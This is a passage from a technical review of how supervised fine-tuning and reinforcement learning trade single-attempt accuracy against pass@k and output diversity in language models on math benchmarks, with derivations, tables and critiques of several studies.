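With N = 1, F is always 1 and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With N = 256, F is 0.88 when p is 0.001, 0.21 when p is 0.01, and 0.03 when p is 0.02. Training therefore raises the answer's probability to around 1/N and then almost stops raising it.

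On MATH with direct answers, this kept the model far less confident. Results were best when the N used in training was close to the number of attempts allowed at test time. Models trained for many attempts did poorly when allowed only a few. The new loss lets developers choose a point on the trade-off, but the trade-off remains.

The gains in theorem proving were small. In this task, a model proposes one proof step at a time and the Lean proof assistant checks it, so DCO limited the model's confidence at each step. With about 4,000 attempts per theorem, a model trained with cross-entropy solved 37.4% of MiniF2F, a benchmark of formal competition problems. The best DCO setting solved 39.5%, and the two settings that limited confidence most did no better than cross-entropy. A larger gain came from pooling the attempts of five models, each trained with a different limit. Together they solved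 43.6%, compared with 39.5% for the cross-entropy model given the same total number of attempts.

When the Llama-3-8B model wrote out its reasoning, as current models normally do, cross-entropy did much less damage.

| Epoch | Pass@1, cross-entropy | Pass@1, DCO | Pass@64, cross-entropy | Pass@64, DCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 5.0% | 51.2% | 55.3% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 8.3% | 61.7% | 63.1% |
| 5 | 9.9% | 7.8% | 60.9% | 64.3% |

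Pass@64 under cross-entropy rose by ten points and then levelled off; the final 0.8-point drop is within measurement error. The model's confidence in its most likely answer grew less than in the direct-answer experiment. This may be because many lines of reasoning can lead to different final answers, so a model can become surer of each token without settling on one answer.

DCO ended 3.4 points ahead at 64 attempts and 2.1 points behind at one. It also required sampling 64 solutions per training example to estimate the total probability of each answer. The researchers estimated that this sampling took about ten times as much computation as the training step.

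### A classifier with growing weights

Dang and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a linear classifier, a model simple enough to analyse. It multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score s. The probability of one of the two labels is then 1/(1 + e^(−s)). They trained the classifier on artificial data with 1,000 features, enough to separate the training examples perfectly, and tested it on 400 new examples.

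Once the classifier has separated the training examples, doubling all the weights doubles every score and lowers the loss on every example. Gradient descent therefore increases the weights indefinitely, as mathematicians had already proved. Larger weights don't change which label is more probable for a test example, but they move every probability towards 0 or 1.

For example, suppose there are four test examples, three with a score of 1 in favour of the right label and one with a score of 0.5 against it. We then multiply all the weights by ten.

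| Score | Original weights | Ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Pass@1 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Pass@10 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The classifier's pass@1 has risen even though it has learned nothing new. Some of the rise in pass@1 during SFT may have the same cause, as sampled answers become closer to greedy ones. In the actual experiment, pass@1 also kept improving while pass@k dropped, and the success probabilities of individual test examples clustered near 0 and 1.

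Gemma-2-2B's success rates on GSM8K clustered in the same way, and Dang and colleagues link this to its samples becoming less varied. If the model repeats one guess for a problem, its success rate on that problem is close to 1 when the guess is right and close to 0 when it is wrong.

Overconfidence may not be the whole explanation, however. In the classifier, larger weights don't change the ranking of the answers. To test a language model's ranking, Dang and colleagues calculated how often the correct answer was among the model's k most probable answers. Guessing those k answers is the best use of k guesses given the model's ranking, because it never repeats a guess.

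| Guesses | Best checkpoint, sampled | Best checkpoint, top k answers | Last checkpoint, top k answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.5% | 76.0% | 73.0% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 81.4% |
| 8 | 76.0% | 90.1% | 87.8% |

The gap between the first two columns is large because ordinary sampling wastes attempts on repeated or improbable answers. But even when neither checkpoint repeats a guess, the last one scores two to three points lower than the best one. Some correct answers had moved down the model's ranking, which growing confidence alone would not cause. Picking the best of several checkpoints somewhat exaggerates such differences.

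### What the bias–variance bound explains

Dang and colleagues summarise the effect of this clustering near 0 and 1 in the inequality already given for average pass@k. To derive it, write f = 1 − p for the failure rate of a single attempt on one problem. Average pass@k is then 1 − E[f^k], where E stands for the average over problems. For k of 2 or more, raising a number to the power k/2 is a convex operation, so the average of the powers is at least the power of the average (Jensen's inequality):

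E[f^k] = E[(f²)^(k/2)] ≥ (E[f²])^(k/2)

The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. The variance of f equals the variance of p, so E[f²] = m² + v, where m is the average failure rate and v is the variance of success across problems. Therefore

E[pass@k] ≤ 1 − (m² + v)^(k/2)

Dang and colleagues, who call m the bias, overstate the case when they write that the growth in variance "directly explains" the drop in pass@k. In the ten-problem example, m² fell from 0.45 to 0.25 between the early and late checkpoints while v rose from 0.06 to 0.17, so their sum fell. The bound at k = 4 therefore rose from 0.74 to 0.82, even though true pass@4 fell from 0.63 to 0.60.

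This will happen whenever pass@2 improves. Because the inequality is exact at k = 2, the bound for any larger k depends only on pass@2 and rises with it, whether or not pass@k itself improves.

Dang and colleagues measured a drop in pass@2, so the bound moves in the right direction. At k = 8, however, the bound falls by only 0.6 points, while measured pass@8 fell by 2.3. Their OpenThoughts run is a clearer counterexample because pass@16 and pass@32 increased during training along with the variance of success rates on AIME.

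In the ten-problem example, pass@4 falls because the four hard problems raise the average chance that all four attempts fail by 7.3 points. The other six lower it by only 4.4 points, because four attempts usually solved them already. Pass@k falls only when success rates move towards 0, but the variance in those rates can also rise when they move towards 1.

### Where open models lose diversity

SFT is usually one of several training stages after pretraining. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked diversity through these stages in Olmo 3, a family of open 7-billion-parameter models with publicly released intermediate checkpoints. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing. Their main measure, semantic diversity, is the average distance between numerical representations of the responses'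 meanings.

Olmo 3 has three lines of models. The Think models went through SFT on reasoning traces from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then direct preference optimization (DPO), and then RL. DPO trains on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The Instruct models went through the same stages, but their data came from a wider range of sources and had no reasoning traces. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to RL.

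| Line | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7 | 93% |

All figures are percentages of the base model's diversity. In the Instruct row, SFT on new data started from the Think model after its SFT stage and raised diversity from 38% to 62%. This fits the cross-entropy account, in which a model moves towards the variety of its training data, whether that is narrower or broader than its current output. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the number of teachers made the difference, but the two datasets also differ in format and subject matter, so the comparison can't isolate that effect.

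Reasoning before answering might also have made the Think models' answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by suppressing the written reasoning. They concluded that diversity did not recover and that the loss must therefore lie in the model's weights. This holds for the mathematics tasks. On GSM8K, semantic diversity stayed at about 0.05, compared with 0.17 for the base model. But on one summarisation task, diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, although the summaries became much worse.

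The narrowing also occurs with ordinary instruction data. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with example responses. They measured how much the wording of a model's responses to the same prompt overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 100. On short instructions, the overlap rose for all six models, including from 13.9 to 45.0 for OLMo-2-13B. On story continuation, it rose for every model except Qwen-3-8B, which Alibaba had already post-trained.

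Klypa and Cherednichenko propose that a model's answers narrow because it neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgets some of what it learned in pretraining. They show that modifying the loss to counter either cause preserves more diversity. But both modified losses also weaken the training signal on tokens the model already predicts confidently, so the results support overconfidence as a cause equally well.

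### How far diversity stands in for pass@k

Karouzos and colleagues report both semantic diversity and pass@16 for the geometry problems in MATH.

| Olmo 3 checkpoint | Semantic diversity | Accuracy | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.198 | 23% | 50.3% |
| Think, after SFT | 0.107 | 50% | 59.5% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 0.179 | 26% | 61.0% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.096 | 23% | 54.9% |
| Instruct, final | 0.101 | 43% | 63.3% |

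Diversity fell by almost half from the base model to the Think model after SFT, while pass@16 rose by nine points. The OpenThoughts run also combined lower diversity with higher pass@16. In the Instruct line, by contrast, pass@16 fell when DPO halved diversity. The RL stage then raised pass@16 by eight points with almost no change in diversity.

The gains over the base model may be somewhat inflated. All models sampled at temperature 0.6, though the base model's developers recommend 1.0, and the training data overlapped with these test problems.

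Some of the lost variety was in incorrect responses. To exclude these, Karouzos and colleagues compared only the correct responses. On the mathematics tasks, more than half of the fall in diversity remained, so the correct responses had become more alike too. This similarity alone need not lower pass@k. The diversity measure also covers only the text of the final response. For the Think models, the researchers removed the reasoning before comparing responses, so two solutions that used different methods could look the same.

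Diversity is more informative when two models are equally accurate. On the algebra problems in MATH, the final Think model with its reasoning suppressed and an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both answered about 49% of attempts correctly. The RL-Zero model's responses were more than twice as diverse, and its pass@16 was 79.2%, compared with 68.2% for the Think model. When two models have the same average success rate, the one that repeats itself more has more problems it almost always solves and more it almost never solves.

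## The 2024 experiment in which reinforcement learning raised both measures

In 2024, Havrilla and colleagues found that RL raised greedy accuracy and pass@96 together. They suggested that a model's answers narrow when it trains repeatedly on one fixed solution per problem, and narrow less when the training solutions are varied and keep changing. They tested Meta's 2023 open models Llama-2 7B and Llama-2 13B on GSM8K and on SVAMP, another set of short arithmetic word problems. Only the GSM8K experiments are relevant to the trade-off, because the SVAMP runs did not include SFT.

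The researchers first fine-tuned each model for four epochs on GSM8K's human-written solutions, in batches of 128, for a total of about 230 parameter updates. They then applied several RL methods, of which expert iteration and PPO are the most relevant here.

### Expert iteration

Expert iteration alternates between sampling solutions and fine-tuning on the good ones. It went as follows:

1. The SFT model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem at temperature 1.0, about 717,000 in all.
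2. A program discarded the solutions with a wrong final answer and removed duplicates from the rest.
3. The researchers went back to the original Llama model and fine-tuned it on the remaining solutions, with the same loss and settings as in SFT.
4. The new model wrote another 96 solutions per problem, the correct ones joined those from earlier rounds, and the cycle repeated until accuracy on held-out problems stopped improving.

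Both model sizes reached their best greedy accuracy after two rounds. Havrilla and colleagues found the restart in step 3 crucial for the best performance. It also means that the final model inherits only data from the SFT model, not parameters. (They call the restart point the pretrained base model but elsewhere describe all their models as instruction-tuned, so it is unclear which version of Llama-2 they used.)

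### PPO

PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, started from the SFT model and kept training it. In each cycle, the model wrote 1,024 solutions at temperature 0.7, four for each of 256 problems, and earned a reward of 1 for each correct final answer. An extra branch of the network estimated, at each token, how much reward the model could expect from that point on. The advantage A measures how much better or worse a token turned out than this expectation. Training then maximised the average over tokens of

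min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where r is the token's current probability divided by the probability it had when the model sampled it, and "clip" keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If a token did better than expected, raising its probability increases the objective until r reaches 1 + ε, and after that there is nothing more to gain. With ε = 0.2, for example, the incentive for a token sampled at probability 0.5 runs out at 0.6. Tokens that did worse than expected lose probability under a similar limit.

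The researchers sampled 1,024 solutions from the model, trained it on them for four passes in minibatches of 256, and then sampled a new batch, so the training data changed every 16 updates. Training ran for 4,000 updates, but accuracy peaked after roughly 940, or about 60,000 sampled solutions. The researchers kept the checkpoint that did best on a validation set.

Two other features kept the model close to its starting point. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 discouraged large shifts from the SFT model's output probabilities. Without a sizeable penalty, the model collapsed after about a hundred updates. The researchers also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the existing parameters and trains a small correction to each parameter matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, here of rank 128. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that leaves about 1 million numbers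 to train instead of 17 million.

### The scores

To see how the amount of SFT mattered, Havrilla and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7B model for only two epochs before running PPO on it.

| Llama-2 7B on GSM8K | Greedy accuracy | Maj@96 | Pass@96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, two epochs | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| SFT, four epochs | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| PPO after two epochs of SFT | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
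| PPO after four epochs of SFT | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Expert iteration | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Two more epochs of SFT raised greedy accuracy by five points and lowered pass@96 by four. PPO raised greedy accuracy, majority-vote accuracy and pass@96, whether it started from the model before or after those extra epochs. Expert iteration gave the best greedy and majority-vote accuracy.

The two-epoch model also found more distinct correct solutions, averaging 3.7 per training problem in 96 attempts, compared with 2.9 for the four-epoch model. Havrilla and colleagues point out that PPO raised the two-epoch model's greedy accuracy by seven points and the other's by three. But the two models finished only a point apart after PPO, so most of the two-epoch model's extra gain made up for its lower starting accuracy.

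The 13B results are more mixed. Expert iteration raised greedy accuracy from 0.48 to 0.53 and pass@96 from 0.84 to 0.88. PPO reached 0.51 and 0.85. Three PPO variants, which used a learned scoring model, rewards for intermediate steps, or both, also improved greedy accuracy by two or three points, but their pass@96 scores were 0.83, 0.81 and 0.83, all below the initial 0.84. Expert iteration raised both measures at both model sizes, while PPO did so reliably only for the 7B model, where one variant still fell a point short on pass@96.

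In another set of runs, the researchers skipped SFT and started RL from models given only two worked examples in the prompt. Both measures rose sharply. PPO took the 7B model from 0.05 to 0.32 in greedy accuracy and from 0.22 to 0.50 in pass@96, and the 13B model from 0.03 to 0.41 and from 0.27 to 0.83. Part of the gain comes from a weak baseline. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports greedy accuracies of 0.146 and 0.287 for Llama-2 7B and 13B with eight worked examples in the prompt. The 7B model's pass@96 also ended far below the 0.76 reached by two epochs of SFT, so for the smaller model RL alone was a poor substitute for training on worked solutions.

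### Whether RL extended pass@96

Havrilla and colleagues conclude that expert iteration and PPO improve greedy accuracy and pass@n at the same time, but their results section says that RL improves greedy accuracy "without impacting pass@96 performance". The two statements use different baselines. Compared with the four-epoch SFT model, from which most of the RL runs started, pass@96 was five points higher with PPO and eight points higher with expert iteration. Compared with the two-epoch model, the same two runs were only one point and four points higher.

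Stopping SFT early therefore recovers four of PPO's five points, but only four of expert iteration's eight. Havrilla and colleagues attribute expert iteration's apparent lead entirely to overtraining of the SFT model, which slightly overstates the effect. But overtraining may explain more of the lead than the table suggests, because they report no one-epoch checkpoint, and pass@96 could have been even higher there. Cobbe and colleagues' generator, for example, peaked within the first few epochs.

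Stopping SFT early leaves greedy accuracy at only 0.36 in the two-epoch model, whereas PPO after four epochs beats both SFT models on greedy accuracy and pass@96. A developer who uses RL therefore doesn't have to choose between a checkpoint that is good at one attempt and another that is good at 96. In this sense RL raised both measures, although the 7B model's best pass@96 after RL (0.81, from expert iteration with a learned scoring model) was only five points above that of the two-epoch SFT model.

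The run that started from two epochs of SFT is the best evidence that RL can do more than undo overtraining, because RL improved on the higher of the two SFT pass@96 scores. It raised pass@96 from 0.76 to 0.80 and greedy accuracy from 0.36 to 0.43.

Still, the researchers concluded that their models had explored little beyond what they had already learned in pretraining and SFT. Pass@96 levelled off early in RL training, and PPO needed only tens of thousands of samples to reach its best accuracy. In games, where networks often learn from scratch, PPO usually needs far fewer samples than expert iteration. In this experiment, the two needed a similar number once the researchers cut expert iteration's samples from 96 to 4 per problem, which lowered its accuracy by a few points.

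### Sampling error

Gaps of four or five points could partly reflect which problems happened to be in the test set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. When each question counts as solved or unsolved, the standard error of a score s on n questions is

√(s(1 − s)/n)

and the standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. OpenAI's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* gives 1,319 test problems. A pass@96 of 0.72 then has a standard error of 1.24 points and one of 0.76 has 1.18, so their difference has a standard error of 1.71.

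| Comparison on pass@96 | Change | Size in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, two to four epochs of SFT | −0.04 | 2.3 |
| 7B, four epochs of SFT to PPO | +0.05 | 3.0 |
| 7B, four epochs of SFT to expert iteration | +0.08 | 4.8 |
| 7B, two epochs of SFT to PPO | +0.04 | 2.5 |
| 13B, four epochs of SFT to PPO | +0.01 | 0.7 |
| 13B, four epochs of SFT to expert iteration | +0.04 | 3.0 |

All of these changes except PPO's on the 13B model are significant by the usual standard of 1.96 standard errors. The significance of the four-point changes is less certain because Havrilla and colleagues rounded their scores to two decimals. A reported drop from 0.76 to 0.72 could be anything from three to five points, or 1.8 to 2.9 standard errors.

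Comparing the results question by question would be more precise. Two versions of one model tend to do badly on the same questions, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the differences on each question. If the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the drop during SFT would shrink from 1.7 points to 1.2, and the drop would be 3.3 standard errors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) describes how such pairing, especially with repeated samples, can reveal differences several times smaller in controlled experiments. Pairing requires the results for each question, but Havrilla and colleagues published only averages.

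Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs. Fine-tuning the same model twice, with the examples in a different order, gives two somewhat different models. Havrilla and colleagues report one score per setting, without error bars or any mention of repeated runs. A similar study, *Beyond Human Data* (2023), suggests that this variation matters. It found slightly lower accuracy after training on 4,000 questions than on 2,000, and attributed the drop to possible variance in fine-tuning that was too expensive to measure. Expert iteration's eight-point lead is unlikely to be noise, but a four-point difference could change noticeably in a second run.

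### Varied data as the explanation

SFT trains repeatedly on a fixed set of solutions, while an RL model keeps generating new ones to train on. Havrilla and colleagues argue that this makes RL's training data more diverse and lets the model train for longer without losing pass@96.

Expert iteration is the best support for this argument. It uses the same cross-entropy loss and settings as SFT, so the loss cannot explain why expert iteration reached a pass@96 of 0.80 and SFT only 0.72, but the training data can. When a problem has only one solution in the training set, cross-entropy pushes that solution's probability towards 1. When it has three equally frequent solutions, the loss is lowest when each has a probability of one third, so a model that fits the training set perfectly still produces all three.

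Havrilla and colleagues do not say how large the filtered training set was. If the SFT model found 2.9 distinct solutions per problem, as in their count, the first round would have produced about 22,000 solutions, three times as many as in the human-written set. A higher sampling temperature or a stricter definition of a duplicate would make the filtered set larger.

Expert iteration also shows that the data do not have to change during training. Within each round, the model makes several passes over a fixed set, as in SFT. The set differs from SFT's only in that it contains more solutions per problem and a model wrote them.

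The reason PPO gained pass@96 is harder to isolate. Its pass@96 rose over the roughly 940 updates before its accuracy peaked, whereas SFT's fell four points over about 117 updates between the second and fourth epochs. But PPO's learning rate was a twentieth of SFT's initial rate, and the KL penalty and LoRA further limited how much the model changed.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that LoRA alone can preserve some variety in the same size of Llama-2. The researchers fine-tuned the model on programming examples and drew 50 answers to each HumanEval problem. Ordinary fine-tuning produced fewer distinct answers than the base model, both correct and incorrect, and LoRA fell in between. They counted answers as distinct if the text differed at all, so the measure is crude.

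These restraints can explain why PPO did not lower pass@96, but not why PPO raised it. They keep a model near its starting point, which for the 7B model was the four-epoch SFT model with a pass@96 of 0.72. Its rise to 0.77 must have another cause, such as the reward or the varied data. On the 13B model, pass@96 rose only from 0.84 to 0.85, and the restraints alone might explain that result.

One PPO variant gave the model extra reward for intermediate steps that matched the reference solution. The model still wrote its own training data, and greedy accuracy was only a point lower than with ordinary PPO, but pass@96 was six points lower on the 7B model (0.71 against 0.77) and four points lower on the 13B model (0.81 against 0.85). Havrilla and colleagues suggest that such rewards encourage overfitting to the exact training solutions. Self-generated data was therefore not enough to improve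 pass@96 when the reward favoured one way of solving the problem.

### Self-generated data or simply more solutions

Expert iteration provides more solutions per problem than the human-written set, and the model writes them. Yuan and colleagues ran experiments before Havrilla's which suggest that the number of different solutions matters a great deal. They ran, in effect, a single round of expert iteration on GSM8K. They sampled 100 solutions per problem from an SFT model, kept one correct solution for each distinct list of equations, added these to the human-written set and fine-tuned the base model on the result.

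| Training data for Llama-2 7B | Distinct solutions sampled per problem | Greedy accuracy | Maj@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | none | 41.6% | 55.4% |
| With its own samples | 5.2 | 47.5% | 58.7% |
| With samples from four models | 12.8 | 50.3% | 65.6% |

Keeping all the near-duplicates made little difference, which suggests that variety matters more than quantity. The most varied set combined solutions from four Llama models, so the model being trained did not need to generate all its own data. Llama 33B had memorised the human solutions so well that it produced only 2.8 distinct solutions per problem. It did not improve when trained on its own samples, but it did when trained on solutions pooled from several models.

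Yuan and colleagues found that models trained on the pooled solutions used more distinct calculations to reach correct answers on test problems, but they did not report pass@k.

Factors other than the number of solutions also matter. *Beyond Human Data* used about 5,000 MATH questions for which Google's PaLM 2-L had found a correct answer. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on one human-written solution per question and another on one model-written solution. The model-written solutions gave higher accuracy, and using many solutions over several rounds improved it further. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) also reports gains over repeated rounds of self-training with one solution per question and a constant amount of data.

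*Beyond Human Data* suggests that model-written solutions may work better because they resemble what the model would write anyway. This resemblance might help because cross-entropy training changes a model less when the model already assigns high probability to a solution's tokens. Unfamiliar phrasing in a human-written solution causes larger changes to the model's wording that have nothing to do with the mathematics.

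In that study, self-training also raised pass@k for PaLM 2-L at every k tested, and the gain was usually largest at k = 1. However, the study compared self-training with the base model, so it doesn't show whether self-training would also beat a well-chosen SFT checkpoint.

More recent evidence is mixed on who should write the solutions. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) compares several sources of training data for Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic.

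| Source of the solutions | Pass@1 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| The model's own first attempts, correct ones only | 55.2% |
| Llama-70B | 60.5% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7% |
| The model's own revised attempts, correct ones only | 63.0% |
| A version of the model after RL | about 88% |

The paper concludes that a model learns better from its own kind of data than from other models' solutions. The table only partly supports this. The RL-trained version already solved 91% of the puzzles, so its solutions may have been better for reasons other than familiarity. Training on the model's own first attempts, the closest match to expert iteration, produced worse results than training on solutions from either outside model.

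*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) gives stronger evidence that variety in the training data helps. The researchers had models produce deliberately different approaches to the same coding or narrative task, then trained the models on the results. Training on these small sets worked better than training on ordinary repeated samples, even those drawn at high temperature, or on larger sets from a stronger teacher.

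### Later rounds of self-training

Training on self-generated data does not preserve the variety of solutions indefinitely. In the runs that started without SFT, Havrilla and colleagues found that diversity and accuracy both increased over the first two rounds of expert iteration. After that, the number of distinct sequences of calculations levelled off or fell slightly, while greedy accuracy rose slowly. They interpreted this as the beginning of the same overfitting that occurs in SFT. By the fourth round, the 13B model worded almost every solution differently, but the variety of its calculations had peaked at round two.

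*Progress or Regress?* (2024) found a steadier decline in diversity. The researchers repeatedly trained models on their own outputs, using either SFT or DPO, and diversity fell from round to round among both correct and incorrect answers. But they measured diversity by overlap in wording and similarity in meaning, and diversity can fall by either measure while pass@k rises.

The effect on pass@k seems to depend on how wrong answers are filtered out. *Mind the Gap* (2024) describes repeated self-training of Qwen-1.5 7B on GSM8K. Pass@k did not deteriorate over the rounds when the researchers filtered solutions with the true answers, but it did when they used a larger model, Qwen-1.5 72B, to judge correctness. The larger model sometimes accepted a wrong answer, and training then concentrated the smaller model's outputs on that answer. Havrilla and colleagues had the true answers for every training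 problem, so their expert iteration avoided this source of deterioration.

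## How reinforcement learning can widen or narrow the set of problems solved

Training on a single problem with reinforcement learning (RL) should raise both pass@1 and pass@k on that problem, because both depend only on p, the probability that one sample is correct, and the reward pushes p up. Pass@k can still fall across a benchmark, because training on one problem can lower the success rate on another, and because RL can only reinforce correct answers that the model samples.

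### The optimum for one problem

Many RL methods maximise the average reward minus a KL penalty. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes solution y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. The objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The second sum is the KL divergence between the two models. It is zero when they assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. A larger β penalizes this divergence more heavily.

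To find the best π, we add a multiplier λ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Only r(y) and the logarithm differ between solutions, so

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this derivation and describes the result as an exponential tilt of the starting model by the reward.

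If correct solutions get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor, e^(1/β), and leaves the probabilities of wrong solutions unchanged, then rescales them all to sum to 1. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions and the factor is 10 (β ≈ 0.43).

| Solution | Before | Multiplied | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correct solution | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.65 |
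| Second correct solution | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| All wrong solutions | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.13 |

Pass@1 rises from 0.40 to 0.87, and pass@4 rises from 0.87 to almost 1. The first correct solution is still three times as probable as the second.

Harder problems also improve, because the formula multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by the same factor for every problem. If p starts at 0.01, it rises to 0.09, and pass@16 rises from 0.15 to 0.79. If a model could reach this optimum on every problem separately, pass@k would not fall on any problem at any k.

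Real training stops far short of the optimum. Havrilla and colleagues' PPO runs used a β of 0.05, which makes the factor e^20, or about 485 million. At that optimum, a model would solve a problem 99.8% of the time even if it had started at one success in a million attempts. The formula gives the optimum for a model that can set the probability of each solution freely. It doesn't describe the path training takes or how far it gets.

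### How training loses alternative correct solutions

Without the KL penalty, the objective rewards all correct solutions equally. If a problem has two correct solutions, a model that always writes the first earns an average reward of 1, and so does a model that alternates between them. The update rule and chance in sampling then determine which solutions the model keeps producing.

Dang and colleagues analyse a bandit, a simple choice among fixed options, in which several options earn a reward of 1 and one earns 0. They prove that reinforcement learning eventually settles on only one of the rewarded options. The simplest algorithm they consider is REINFORCE, which samples one option at a time. If the option earns a reward, REINFORCE changes the options' scores in the same way as a step of supervised fine-tuning towards that option. Otherwise, the scores stay the same.

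If the model starts with the probabilities in the table and samples the first correct solution, one step of size 1 changes them from 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 to 0.59, 0.09 and 0.32. The second solution loses probability even though it is also correct, and the model is now more likely to sample the first one next. According to the theorem, if the steps are small enough, the probability of a single correct option approaches 1 under both REINFORCE and GRPO.

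Correct solutions that start out equally likely do not stay equally likely either. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) gave a toy model the same probability for each of three correct outputs and trained it with GRPO. Whichever output happened to appear more often early on came to dominate. In their analysis, when one correct solution is already ahead, the logarithm of its lead grows at each step in proportion to the gap in probability. A solution with a probability far below 1/G, where G is the number of samples per group, rarely appears and so is rarely reinforced.

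This weakens the hypothesis that RL protects pass@k by training on the model's own samples, which would keep the training data varied. Without some restraint, the samples become less varied as training goes on.

The KL penalty provides such a restraint. Dang and colleagues prove that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, the correct options keep their starting proportions relative to one another, as in the tilt formula. Training then preserves the starting model's variety among correct solutions but can't add to it. The theorem doesn't cover GRPO, and some recent methods drop the penalty.

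A network may also be unable to represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) illustrates this with a toy model that writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. But the model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first token when choosing the last. The easiest way for it to reach high accuracy is to repeat one token. Raising 1/β weakens the KL penalty. With 1/β at 2, the most likely sequence had a probability of 37%. At 5, three sequences of repeated tokens shared 97% of the probability, and at 10 a single sequence had 97%. A weak KL penalty can therefore fail to keep the original proportions. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction for real language models, without a formal guarantee.

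Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, separate two effects that they call selection bias and reinforcement bias. In their setting, the model draws N solutions once. Each correct solution drawn gets a reward of 1, and every other solution gets 0, including correct ones that the model did not draw. Training then moves the model to the KL-regularised optimum for these rewards.

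Selection bias makes correct solutions more likely to be rewarded if they are already probable. A solution y appears at least once in N draws with probability 1 − (1 − π₀(y))^N, so with eight draws the chance is 94% for the first solution in the example and 57% for the second. If only the first appears, the probabilities become 0.81, 0.03 and 0.16. The second solution's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.03, which lowers its chance of appearing in another eight draws from 57% to 20%.

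Reinforcement bias concerns the size of the gain. When the model has found every correct solution, each one gains probability in proportion to what it had before. In the example, the first gains 0.35 and the second 0.12. Gai and colleagues say that this sharpens the distribution, but the ratio between the two solutions is still three to one. Their own measure of diversity depends only on how the correct solutions share their total probability, so it doesn't change either. In this setting, only selection bias makes the correct solutions less varied. (Their remedy, differential smoothing, gives extra reward to correct solutions that the starting model considered improbable.)

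None of these results implies a lower pass@k on the problem itself, since any correct solution counts. In the one-step REINFORCE example, the second solution lost probability while p rose from 0.40 to 0.68. Dang and colleagues' proof of the collapse begins by showing that the wrong option's probability goes to zero, so pass@k on that problem approaches 1 for every k, even with one solution left. The collapse can lower pass@k only if the lost solutions were useful on other problems, so Lochab and colleagues go too far when they say that it explains why RL raises pass@1 and lowers pass@k.

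### Strategies shared across problems

Benchmarks measure pass@k on problems that were not in the training set. Training can raise or lower pass@k on them only through what they share with the training problems. The same network parameters produce the solutions to both sets of problems, so a pattern that training strengthens on one problem will appear in solutions to others.

Suppose a model has two strategies and uses them in the same proportions on every problem. Strategy A always solves the first three of four problems and never solves the last. Strategy B solves only the last. Training raises the model's use of A from 60% to 95% and lowers its use of B from 40% to 5%.

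| Score | 60% A, 40% B | 95% A, 5% B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Pass@2 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Pass@4 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Pass@16 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Pass@64 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The trained model does better with one attempt but worse with two or more. With 64 attempts it is almost as good, because a strategy with a 5% share will usually appear at least once. If B's share had fallen to 0.1%, pass@64 would be only 0.77.

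*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) builds a theory on this kind of model. The tilt formula applies again, but to strategies, and a strategy's reward is its average success over all problems, which is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. With a β of about 0.2, training to the KL-regularised optimum moves the split between A and B from 60/40 to 95/5. This shift doesn't depend on sampling error, and the KL penalty limits it but doesn't prevent it. With a β of 0.05, B's share at the optimum would be about 0.003%.

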